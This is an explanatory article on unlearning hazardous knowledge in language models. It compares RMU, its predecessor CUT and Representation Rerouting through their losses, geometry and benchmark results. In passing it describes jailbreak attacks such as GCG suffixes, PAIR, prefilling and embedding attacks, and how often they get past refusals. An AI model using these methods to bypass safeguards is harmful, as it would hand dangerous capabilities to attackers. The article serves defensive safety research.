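# Unlearning by pushing activations toward random or constant target vectors

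## What it means to unlearn by changing activations

Unlearning by changing activations is a way to remove chosen knowledge from a large language model after its main training. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to make each prediction. Developers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that its activations change greatly on text about a hazardous subject and stay almost the same on other text. The later stages of the model then cannot use the activations they receive for the hazardous text, and the model stops giving correct answers on the subject. The best-known method of this kind is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the activations toward a random vector.

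Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law, where a person asks for particular records to be deleted. In principle, the standard of success there is clear. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model with the same statistical distribution as one trained from scratch without those records. With hazardous knowledge, there is no list of records to delete. A model's competence in virology may derive from thousands of documents that nobody has identified, so the developer has to describe the target knowledge explicitly and find another way to test whether it is gone.

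### Why refusals are not enough

The usual safeguard against misuse is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this safeguard can be bypassed. The openly released chat model Yi-34B at first declined a question about making influenza more virulent. They then ran GCG, an automatic search for a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a compliant answer more likely when a user adds it to the end of the prompt. Within 50 steps, the model began to answer. The main argument for unlearning is that breaking the refusal would not help an attacker if the model lacked the knowledge.

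Another option is to filter hazardous text out of the training data. That works only until someone fine-tunes the model on the missing text, which some companies let customers do through their online interfaces. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning after any such fine-tuning, before the model answers queries. The case for unlearning is weaker when anyone can download the model's weights, and Li and colleagues concede that their method does not stop a user from training the knowledge back in. Unlearning also hurts legitimate users, since much of what helps attackers in computer security also helps defenders. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted researchers.

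Unlearning and refusal are still hard to tell apart from outside the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the influence of the knowledge recoverable. Neither a refusal nor a change to the weights during training proves that the knowledge was removed.

### Activations, length and direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes it as input, along with the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds its own result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into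 a probability for every possible next token. A change to an activation at an early layer therefore carries through to the later layers and the output probabilities.

Training can change the length of an activation vector, its direction, or both. If a token's activation is (3, 4), its length, or norm, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their norms. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but points the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. The vector (4, −3) has the same length as (3, 4) but is orthogonal to it (at right angles), so the cosine is 0. For (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, the cosine is −1.

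### The two-part objective

Training works by reducing a number, the loss. Most unlearning methods that work by optimisation use a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget loss measures how far the model is from the intended change on the forget set, a collection of texts about the unwanted subject. The retain loss measures how much the model has changed on the retain set, a collection of ordinary text. The developer sets the weight α according to how much worse the model may perform on ordinary text in return for more forgetting. Without the retain loss, the problem would be trivial, because wrecking the whole model also removes the hazardous knowledge.

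In RMU, both parts of the loss are squared distances between activations. Suppose the target for hazardous text is (8, −6). The activation (3, 4) is at a squared distance of 5² + 10² = 125 from it, and training reduces that distance. On ordinary text, the reference is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model. If the copy gives (1, 2) and the model being trained has drifted to (1, 3), the retain loss is 1, multiplied by α. The two models are identical at the first step, so the retain loss is zero and affects training only after the model starts to drift. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B and to 350 for Yi-34B. The target in this example is also twice as long as the original activation and orthogonal to it. Reaching it changes both the length and the direction of the activation, so it is hard to tell afterwards which change did the damage.

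Their forget set for biology consisted of the scientific papers that experts had used to write the test questions, not the questions themselves. For the retain set, they first collected texts on related but harmless subjects, but found that general Wikipedia text worked better. They attribute this to retain texts that are too close to the forget set reteaching the model what it has just unlearned.

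The older approach applies the forget loss to the model's outputs. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort twelve methods by where they apply this loss. Some methods lower the probability that the model assigns to the forget texts. The simplest of these is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and often changes the model so much that it collapses. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a more restrained version that treats the forget texts as dispreferred answers. Other methods train the model to reply with a rejection such as "I don't know", and a third group, which includes RMU, applies the loss to activations at an intermediate layer.

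An activation loss constrains the model's state partway through the network, and the outputs change as a result, whereas an output loss constrains only the final probabilities, which training can reach through any internal changes. An activation loss also needs only text on the subject, not questions or model answers. It takes little compute, since Li and colleagues calculate the loss at a single layer and update the weights of only that layer and the two before it. But the loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

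### WMDP, MMLU and what counts as success

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU, is the most widely used test for this kind of unlearning. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A typical biology question is about the mutation that often arises in one region of the poliovirus genome as the virus adapts to cell culture. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related knowledge as a proxy, because a public list of dangerous facts would itself be a hazard. A low score suggests that a model lacks what an attacker needs. A model that scores high is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

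One check supported using the public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive ones. The researchers had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The usual test of the knowledge that should survive is MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 tasks, from history to law (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond forgetting*). A model that guesses scores about 25% on either WMDP or MMLU, so unlearning succeeds when the WMDP score falls to about 25% and the MMLU score stays the same. A WMDP score far below 25% would be a warning sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it retains some trace of it.

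Li and colleagues report these figures for Zephyr-7B. SCRUB uses an output loss that drives the model's predictions on forget texts away from those of the original model. MT-Bench tests conversation, with another language model scoring the responses from 1 to 10.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
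| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

RMU lowers the biology score from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2, a loss of 84%, while MMLU loses 3% of its margin over chance. The chemistry score, which the researchers did not try to reduce, stays at 45.8%. SCRUB removes about half of the biology score above chance and leaves a model that can barely hold a conversation. The comparison may overstate RMU's advantage somewhat, because SCRUB is known to do badly when most of the relevant training data is missing.

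Some knowledge still remains, unless the correct letters are very unevenly distributed. Pure guessing on 1,273 questions would score within about 1.2 points of 25% two times out of three, and the model's 31.2% is roughly five times that far from 25%. The MMLU average also hides large drops in some subjects. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance, on virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security, although much of that material is introductory.

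A more basic objection is that accuracy on four-option questions is a poor guide to what a model can write. Fan and colleagues unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with NPO and with RMU and got WMDP accuracies of 28% and 27%. When the models answered freely instead, the reply contained the correct answer in 70% of cases for the original model, 16% for the RMU model and 2% for the NPO model. A good part of NPO's apparent advantage is probably due to damage to the model's ability to write at all. The NPO model answered one sample question with a single meaningless string repeated many times, and its MMLU score was 46%, against 60% for the RMU model. WMDP accuracy near 25% is therefore only a weak necessary condition for successful unlearning.

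### Why random directions are nearly orthogonal

Methods such as RMU pick their target direction at random. In the thousands of dimensions of a language model, a random direction is very unlikely to coincide with one that is meaningful in the model. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains why with a globe, where the fixed direction is the north pole and the random direction is a random point on the unit sphere. The cosine between the two is the point's first coordinate, measured along the axis through the pole. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 2 that is 0.71, so accidental alignment would be a real concern. For d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

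Dang and colleagues give a guarantee for vectors drawn uniformly on the unit sphere. For any tolerance ε, the absolute cosine with a fixed direction is at most ε with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

The proof uses the fact that the cosine averages zero over the sphere, because every point has an opposite point with the opposite cosine. It also uses the fact that moving a point by some distance changes the cosine by no more than that distance. Lévy's lemma, a standard result about high-dimensional spheres, states that any quantity with this limit on its change stays close to its average on almost all of the sphere.

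With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −4,095 × 0.0025 / 2 ≈ −5.12. Then exp(−5.12) is about 0.006, and twice that is 0.012, so the probability that a random vector stays within the tolerance is at least 98.8%. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. In two dimensions, a random direction comes that close to a right angle only about 3% of the time. The guarantee covers one fixed direction, and a model may contain many meaningful ones, but the bound on the probability of exceeding the tolerance falls quickly as the tolerance grows. At ε = 0.1, the chance that a random vector exceeds the tolerance for even one of a million fixed directions is below 0.3%.

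The condition of uniform drawing matters because *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives near-orthogonality for coordinates that average zero, whereas Li and colleagues draw each coordinate of RMU's target from between 0 and 1. All coordinates of such a target are positive, and two such targets have a cosine of about 0.75 with each other. They are nearly orthogonal to a given concept's direction only if the positive and negative coordinates of that direction roughly cancel. This may well be the usual case. When Dang and colleagues compared random vectors with the directions they had found for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, the cosines clustered around zero.

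A random target usually points neither along the original activation nor along any recognisable concept, and it may also be much longer than the original. Researchers disagree about which of these properties a target needs. Some attribute the unlearning to the target's length, because later layers cannot process an abnormally large activation. Others think the new activation can point in any direction except the original one, as in the method called Representation Rerouting. Still others think the target should carry meaning, so that pushing a model toward a direction such as refusal or truthfulness makes it both forget and behave in a chosen way.

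## The view that a large norm does the work

Li and colleagues came to think that the target vector's length matters most while testing Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), an earlier method they had designed around direction and published in March 2024. CUT pushed a model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* (2024) described this as retraining models to "behave like novices". Seven weeks after publishing CUT, Li and colleagues replaced the novice direction with a random one and renamed the method RMU.

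### The novice direction

CUT takes its direction from a pair of contrasting prompts. For a keyword X such as "bioterrorism" or "penetration testing", the original model processes two short sentences, and CUT subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer:

v = h("You are a novice at X") − h("You are an expert at X")

The sentences are almost identical, so most of what they have in common should cancel out, and v should represent the lack of expertise in X. Li and colleagues computed one such vector for each keyword. For biology they used the categories of the WMDP benchmark, and for cybersecurity they used six phrases such as "malware analysis". At each training step, CUT picks one of the vectors at random and minimises

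L_forget = ‖h_new − (h_old + c·v)‖²

Here h_new is the activation in the model being trained, and h_old is the activation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The target adds a shift to each token's original activation. Li and colleagues expected the direction of the shift to be important. They warned that a badly specified direction could degrade the model in unintended ways and argued that vectors for particular subjects would be more precise than a generic direction.

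CUT also greatly increased the norm of activations. Li and colleagues multiplied v by c = 50 without normalizing it. If the original activation has a norm of 5 and v, the difference between the novice and expert activations, has a norm of 1, the shift has a norm of 50 and the new activation has about ten times the original norm. CUT's benchmark scores therefore could not show whether the novice direction or the larger norm caused the forgetting.

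Early signs suggested that CUT did not make a model answer like a novice, who would write fluently but with little content. Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with GCG, an automatic search for prompt suffixes that had overcome the original model's refusals within 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, the unlearned model answered a question about influenza with gibberish and one about a browser exploit with broken English about errors. These were only two prompts, though, and each ended in 20 tokens of meaningless text, which may have contributed to the incoherence.

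CUT was not reliably precise either. Li and colleagues also used it to remove school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing physics lowered accuracy on physics questions from 38.8% to 22.2% and hardly changed accuracy on mathematics. Removing law lowered accuracy on law from 56.7% to 22.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%.

### What the ablations changed

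On 23 April 2024, Li and colleagues announced in the notes to their code that they had simplified CUT into RMU "with similar performance". In an appendix to the revised paper, they explain that they had run ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether it matters. They concluded that CUT worked mostly because it increased the norm of the activations, and that the novice direction contributed little, so they replaced that direction with a random one of the same norm.

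The appendix covers this in one paragraph and gives no figures. Readers cannot tell how many directions Li and colleagues tried, on which models, or how close the scores were. This is weak evidence for a claim about mechanism, although the later success of RMU is consistent with the claim.

### RMU step by step

RMU draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the residual stream. It divides the resulting vector by its norm to get a unit vector u, then multiplies u by the coefficient c. The target c·u stays fixed throughout training. In Zephyr-7B, where the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, the vector has a norm of about 37 before the division, so at c = 6.5 each coordinate of the target averages about 0.09.

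Each training step uses a batch of hazardous text and a batch of ordinary text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model processes the hazardous batch as far as a chosen layer ℓ, and RMU computes the squared distance from the target, averaged over tokens:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

Both the model and its frozen copy process the ordinary batch, and RMU computes how far apart they are at the same layer:

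L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

RMU adds the two losses, with the retain loss multiplied by α, and updates weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. RMU changes only the MLP weights, because Li and colleagues think the model stores knowledge in the MLPs. The layers after ℓ keep their original weights, so they don't adapt to the activations that RMU produces at layer ℓ.

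The target vector has to stay fixed because the loss is squared. If the target changed at every step, training would settle on the average of the targets, since that point has the smallest average squared distance to them. For directions spread evenly over the sphere, the average is the zero vector, so training would shrink the activations instead of lengthening them.

Apart from the choice of direction, RMU also differs from CUT in that its target is absolute. h_old does not appear in the forget loss, and every token of every hazardous text has the same target vector. If training succeeded completely, the activation at layer ℓ would contain no information about the token or the text before it. CUT's target preserves that information and adds a shift. Replacing CUT with RMU therefore changed the direction and added a training pressure to erase the information in the activations.

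### Settings

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three openly released models. The third, Mixtral-8x7B, has eight MLPs in each layer and sends each token through two of them.

| | Layer of the loss (ℓ) | Layers updated | Coefficient c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 5–7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 13–15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 5–7 | 300 | 1,600 |

The coefficient for Mixtral is 46 times the one for Zephyr, at the same layer and with a residual stream of the same width. A value of c means little except in comparison with the usual norm of the activations, which varies between models and layers. In GPT-2, most activations midway through the network have a norm of about 87, so pushing them toward a target with a norm of 6.5 would make them far smaller. Whether a target's norm is large therefore depends on the usual activation norm, and choosing the target's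 norm is a separate problem.

Researchers still reuse the 2024 values. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) runs RMU with a coefficient of 6.5, computes the loss at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7. It trains only one matrix per layer, which in models built like Zephyr-7B is the matrix that writes the MLP's output into the residual stream. Three such matrices hold about 176 million weights, or 2.4% of a model of that size.

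### The 2024 results

The table gives the scores before and after unlearning for both versions of the method. Li and colleagues published the RMU figures at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024.

| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
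| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed 89% of Yi-34B's margin over chance in biology and 82% of Mixtral's, while lowering MMLU by two points or less. The other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers, left biology at 59.5% and still reduced MMLU to 44.7% and MT-Bench to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, left biology at 50.2% and MMLU at 40.7%.

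The rows for CUT and RMU are similar, which fits the claim that the novice direction contributed little. On Yi-34B, both methods removed nearly the same share of the biology score above chance, and RMU reduced MMLU and MT-Bench scores less. On Zephyr-7B, CUT caused slightly more forgetting. The comparison is not controlled, however, because Li and colleagues revised the benchmark on the day they announced RMU. They removed some questions and repaired others, so even the original models' scores differ between rows. They had also retuned the method, raising the retain weight for Yi-34B from 7 under CUT to 350 under RMU, which may be why RMU preserved more of the model's general ability.

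The eighth version of the preprint, dated 26 November 2026, seems to have brought back old text, so anyone who looks up the paper now may find the wrong method. Its abstract names RMU, but its method and results sections describe CUT and give CUT's figures. Those figures match TIME's March 2024 report that Yi-34B's biology score fell from 76% to 31% and its MMLU score from 73% to 69%. The question counts in the appendix add up to 4,157, the size of the benchmark at its first release, although the abstract gives the later total of 3,668. The seventh version and the ICML paper are the ones to consult for RMU.

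### Why later layers might fail on long activations

Li and colleagues explain RMU by its effect on the layers after layer ℓ. They write that increasing the norm of activations on hazardous text in the earlier layers makes those activations "difficult for later layers to process". They do not say what the difficulty consists of, and the size of the numbers alone does not quite explain it.

Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral all rescale the residual vector to a standard length before each attention and MLP computation. If an activation became 60 times as long but kept its direction, the next attention computation would receive almost exactly the same input as before. But the model does not rescale the residual stream itself, so the layer would add its result to a much longer vector. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles turns an activation of length 5 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 300 by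 less than one degree. The later layers can therefore hardly change the direction of the vector that the model finally converts into a prediction.

Adding a long vector along u also leaves the original content as a small part of the activation. If an activation of norm 5 gains a component of length 300 in an unrelated direction, the original part makes up less than 2% of the length of the rescaled vector that the next layer receives. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) similarly describe the effect as flooding the residual stream with "junk".

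Li and colleagues also tracked activation norms during training, and in Yi-34B the norms on hazardous text grew very large after about 200 steps. This confirms that training moved the activations as intended, but it is weak evidence that the growth makes the model forget, because a target of length 300 forces the norm to grow either way.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) give a second explanation of the damage, which does not centre on length. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, they derive mathematically that steering an intermediate layer toward a random vector lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, so it produces wrong or nonsensical text. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' explanation, since a final vector with little usable information should give no token a clear lead. But it attributes the damage to the random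 target as well as the length.

### Whether the random direction is a handicap

If length does the work, any direction should serve about equally well. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* disputes this.

The 2025 paper argues that a random vector mixes components related to the forget topic with unrelated ones, which wastes part of each update and weakens the forgetting. To fix this, the paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find directions unrelated to the topic. The random vector is then projected onto those directions before training.

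The argument about dilution is probably weaker than it sounds. If a vector points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, an average of k/d of its squared length lies within any given set of k orthogonal directions. If a topic occupied 40 of the 4,096 dimensions in Zephyr-7B, about 1% of the random vector's squared length would lie within them, and removing that part would barely change the target. The forget loss also pulls the original activation toward zero in every direction orthogonal to u, whichever u is drawn. The argument would be stronger if the topic occupied a large part of the space, or if the target's direction were not uniformly random. RMU's target direction is not uniformly random, since all its coordinates are positive.

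*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead criticizes RMU for being "direction agnostic" and pushing on all features alike. Its variant takes a vector of +1s and −1s and multiplies each entry by a score for how important that coordinate is to the forget text. This changes both the direction and how strongly the method pushes on each coordinate, so an improvement over RMU would not show that the random direction was the problem.

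A more direct test is to replace only RMU's vector, as Dang and colleagues did on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, using a vector associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned, so forgetting evidently does not depend on the direction being random. This is consistent with the view that length matters more. However, the models also became more truthful on a separate test, which length alone cannot explain.

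### Length and direction change together

Very long activations do not always disrupt a model. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports three failed attempts to apply RMU to GPT-2. In the first, nearly all the training went into moving the activation of the first token, which had a norm of about 3,000. Many models use the first token as an attention sink, where other tokens direct attention they do not need elsewhere. Because the forget loss squares distances, the first token of a 50-token text would account for about 96% of it with a short target. The model still answered every forget question correctly, but its predictions on text got worse.

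Excluding the first token solved that problem, but the forget and retain prompts shared the same templates, so the two losses pulled in opposite directions on the same words, and accuracy on the forget questions stopped at 99%. The third attempt applied the loss at a later layer and only to the last token of the prompt and the answer. This was still not enough on GPT-2, but the same approach worked on a Qwen3 model after 1,000 steps.

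An unmodified GPT-2 processes an activation of norm 3,000 at the start of every text without trouble, because its later layers were trained with that activation present. A large norm alone therefore doesn't prevent later layers from processing an activation. Li and colleagues' claim is more plausible if it concerns large-norm activations unlike those the later layers received in training, and whether an activation is unfamiliar in this way depends partly on its direction.

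The coefficient c does not isolate length either. Dang, Pham and colleagues found that it also affects how closely the activations on forget text align with the random direction. A simple case shows why. Take an original activation of norm 5, and suppose that training adds a vector of length c at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the new activation and the original is then

5 / √(25 + c²)

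At c = 6.5 this cosine is 0.61, an angle of about 52 degrees. At c = 300 it is 0.017, or about 89 degrees. The longer target therefore both lengthens the activation and makes it nearly perpendicular to its original direction. Replacing the novice direction with a random one of the same norm keeps this rotation, so the ablations behind RMU could rule out the novice direction as the cause without showing that length was the cause. An experiment to separate the effects of length and rotation would have to turn the activations without lengthening them.

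## The view that decoupling is enough

Training can also make an activation useless to later layers by turning it away from its original direction, without specifying a new one. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, which introduced a method called Representation Rerouting (RR). Three of them had also worked on RMU. RR's forget loss depends only on the angle between the new and original activations, so RR seems at first to offer the missing test of turning activations without lengthening them.

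Zou and colleagues designed RR to stop a model from writing harmful text of any kind, even after an attacker gets past its refusals. This goal is broader than removing knowledge of one subject. Attackers can phrase a request in many ways, but Zou and colleagues argue that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that elicits it. They call disrupting these activations circuit breaking.

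Zou and colleagues also considered RMU's loss for this purpose and concluded that a random vector is "neither necessary nor optimal". They objected that the coefficient c needs extensive tuning, and that a random target only indirectly makes the new activation as unhelpful as possible for producing the harmful text. Penalising any remaining similarity to the original activation is more direct. They found that this penalty balanced robustness and capability most effectively, although their comparison with alternative losses was less clear-cut on Mistral-7B.

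### Representation Rerouting step by step

RR freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA) on top of them. Each adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product the model adds to a weight matrix. At rank 16, a common choice, an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Zou and colleagues put adapters in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. Removing the adapters restores the original model, which supplies the reference activations.

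Like RMU, RR uses a harmful batch and an ordinary batch at each training step. On the harmful batch, it compares the new and original activations at layers 10 and 20:

L_forget = ReLU(cos(h_new, h_old))

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The loss is 1 when the two activations point the same way and falls to 0 when they are at right angles. On the ordinary batch, RR measures the distance between the activations:

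L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖

The weights of the two losses change over the T steps of training. At step t, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_forget + α(t/2T) · L_retain

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and T = 150. The weights on the forget and retain losses start near 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and then puts more weight on repairing the side effects. A run takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

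The harmful training set consists of requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. Zou and colleagues removed examples that closely resembled the test questions. In a model with strong refusals, a harmful request would mostly produce the activations of a model about to refuse, so they deleted the request from many examples, leaving only the harmful answer. The activations were then those of a model already giving such an answer. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama-3-8B, examples of refusals.

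The protection depends on what this set covers. When Zou and colleagues split it into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each, the models resisted attacks best in their own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to the other categories better than training on cybercrime did.

### A point and a half-space

RMU's forget loss is zero only at its target vector, whereas RR's is zero throughout the half-space of activations at 90 degrees or more to the original. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, RMU specifies all of them, but RR imposes a single inequality and leaves the activation's length free.

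The difference is visible in two dimensions. If the original activation is (3, 4) and RMU's target happens to have length 20 and point along (0.6, 0.8), the target is (12, 16).

| New activation | Length | Cosine with (3, 4) | RR forget loss | RMU forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 225 |
| (12, 16) | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 425 |
| (−40, 30) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2,900 |
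| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | 0 | 625 |

At (12, 16), RMU has fully succeeded even though the direction has not changed. The next layer rescales its input, so it would work with almost the same vector as before. RR gives (−4, 3) and (−40, 30) the same score, even though the second is ten times as long.

The last row shows why it makes sense to stop at a right angle. Without the ReLU, training would continue until the activation pointed in exactly the opposite direction, and the original could still be identified from it.

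However, orthogonality is a weak condition in high dimensions. Suppose that training grouped the coordinates into pairs and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) became (−4, 3). Every activation would then be orthogonal to its original, and the forget loss would be zero, yet no information would be lost. The model would be protected in this case because the layers after layer 20 have no adapters and cannot learn to use the rotated activations. Decoupling can therefore make information unusable by the existing layers without erasing it, which matters for relearning.

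In high dimensions, pushing activations toward a random target usually also decouples them from the original activations. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to most others, so an activation that reaches RMU's target usually has an RR loss of almost zero.

A long target also decouples an activation well before training reaches it. Suppose the original activation has length 5, the target is at right angles to it, and training covers a tenth of the distance between them. The new activation keeps 4.5 units along the original direction and gains a tenth of the target's length. Its cosine with the original is still 0.99 if the target has length 6.5, but only 0.15 if the target has length 300. Supporters of decoupling can therefore explain why large coefficients work by treating length as a means of turning the activation.

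An experiment by Dang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they trained Zephyr-7B with a fixed random vector, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new vector at every step, the model did not unlearn, and its activations stayed closely aligned with the original ones. The model thus forgot only in the run where its activations decoupled. However, the activations' lengths may also have differed between the two runs, so the result does not show which change caused the forgetting.

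### What circuit breaking achieved

Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complied with. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the tested model complies. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here's". An embedding attack changes the numerical vectors that the model receives in place of words, which requires access to the weights. The average covers ten settings, including some not listed in the table.

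| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The prefilling results support the reasoning behind RR most directly. A prefilled answer skips the point at which a model would normally refuse, but the harmful continuation still passes through layers 10 and 20. A version of Mistral-7B trained to resist GCG had a higher average attack success rate than the RR version, at 31.7%, and a lower MT-Bench score, at 6.00.

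Part of this protection may come from recognising harmful activations, whatever happens to them afterwards. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the same data and stopped the model's answer whenever the classifier flagged a token. Averaged over five settings, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 14.3% of the time with the classifier and 11.2% with RR. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the classifier, so this comparison overstates how well it protects the model.

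Later tests gave more mixed results. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the published circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B with six configurations of an embedding attack and counted only the most harmful answer to each request. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests according to HarmBench's automatic judge, but on only 29% according to another judge, StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues say much of the gap arises because HarmBench's judge tends to mark an answer as harmful from its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. The lower figure is probably closer to the real danger, but it is still three times the rate Zou and colleagues reported for their own embedding attack.

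The method also works unevenly on newer models. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, applied circuit breakers to two newer models and tested them with four attacks that need only access to the prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. General ability hardly changed on either model. The weak result on Qwen may be due to too little training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that the models in its experiments needed 500 training steps, compared with the 150 that Zou and colleagues had used.

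Decoupling is less effective at removing knowledge than at preventing harmful answers. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used circuit breakers to remove biological and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped training as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, a much stricter limit on side effects than most unlearning work sets. Under that limit, accuracy on those facts did not fall meaningfully, dropping by at most one percentage point.

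### Why the activations grew longer

RR doesn't isolate the effect of changing an activation's direction, because the activation's length often changes too. Zou and colleagues tracked activations while their models processed the opening of a harmful answer. The norms often rose dramatically once the circuit breaking began, although the loss contains no term for length. In one Llama-3-8B example, the norms grew clearly at layer 20 but not much at layer 10. In a Mistral-7B example, they disguised a key word by putting hyphens between its letters. The cosines fell only slightly while the norms in later layers rose sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the view that decoupling is what makes RR work.

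The mathematics of the cosine offers a partial explanation. Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024), in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, studied networks that learn to recognise images by increasing the cosine between two vectors. They proved that the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector it acts on, with size

sin φ / ‖h‖

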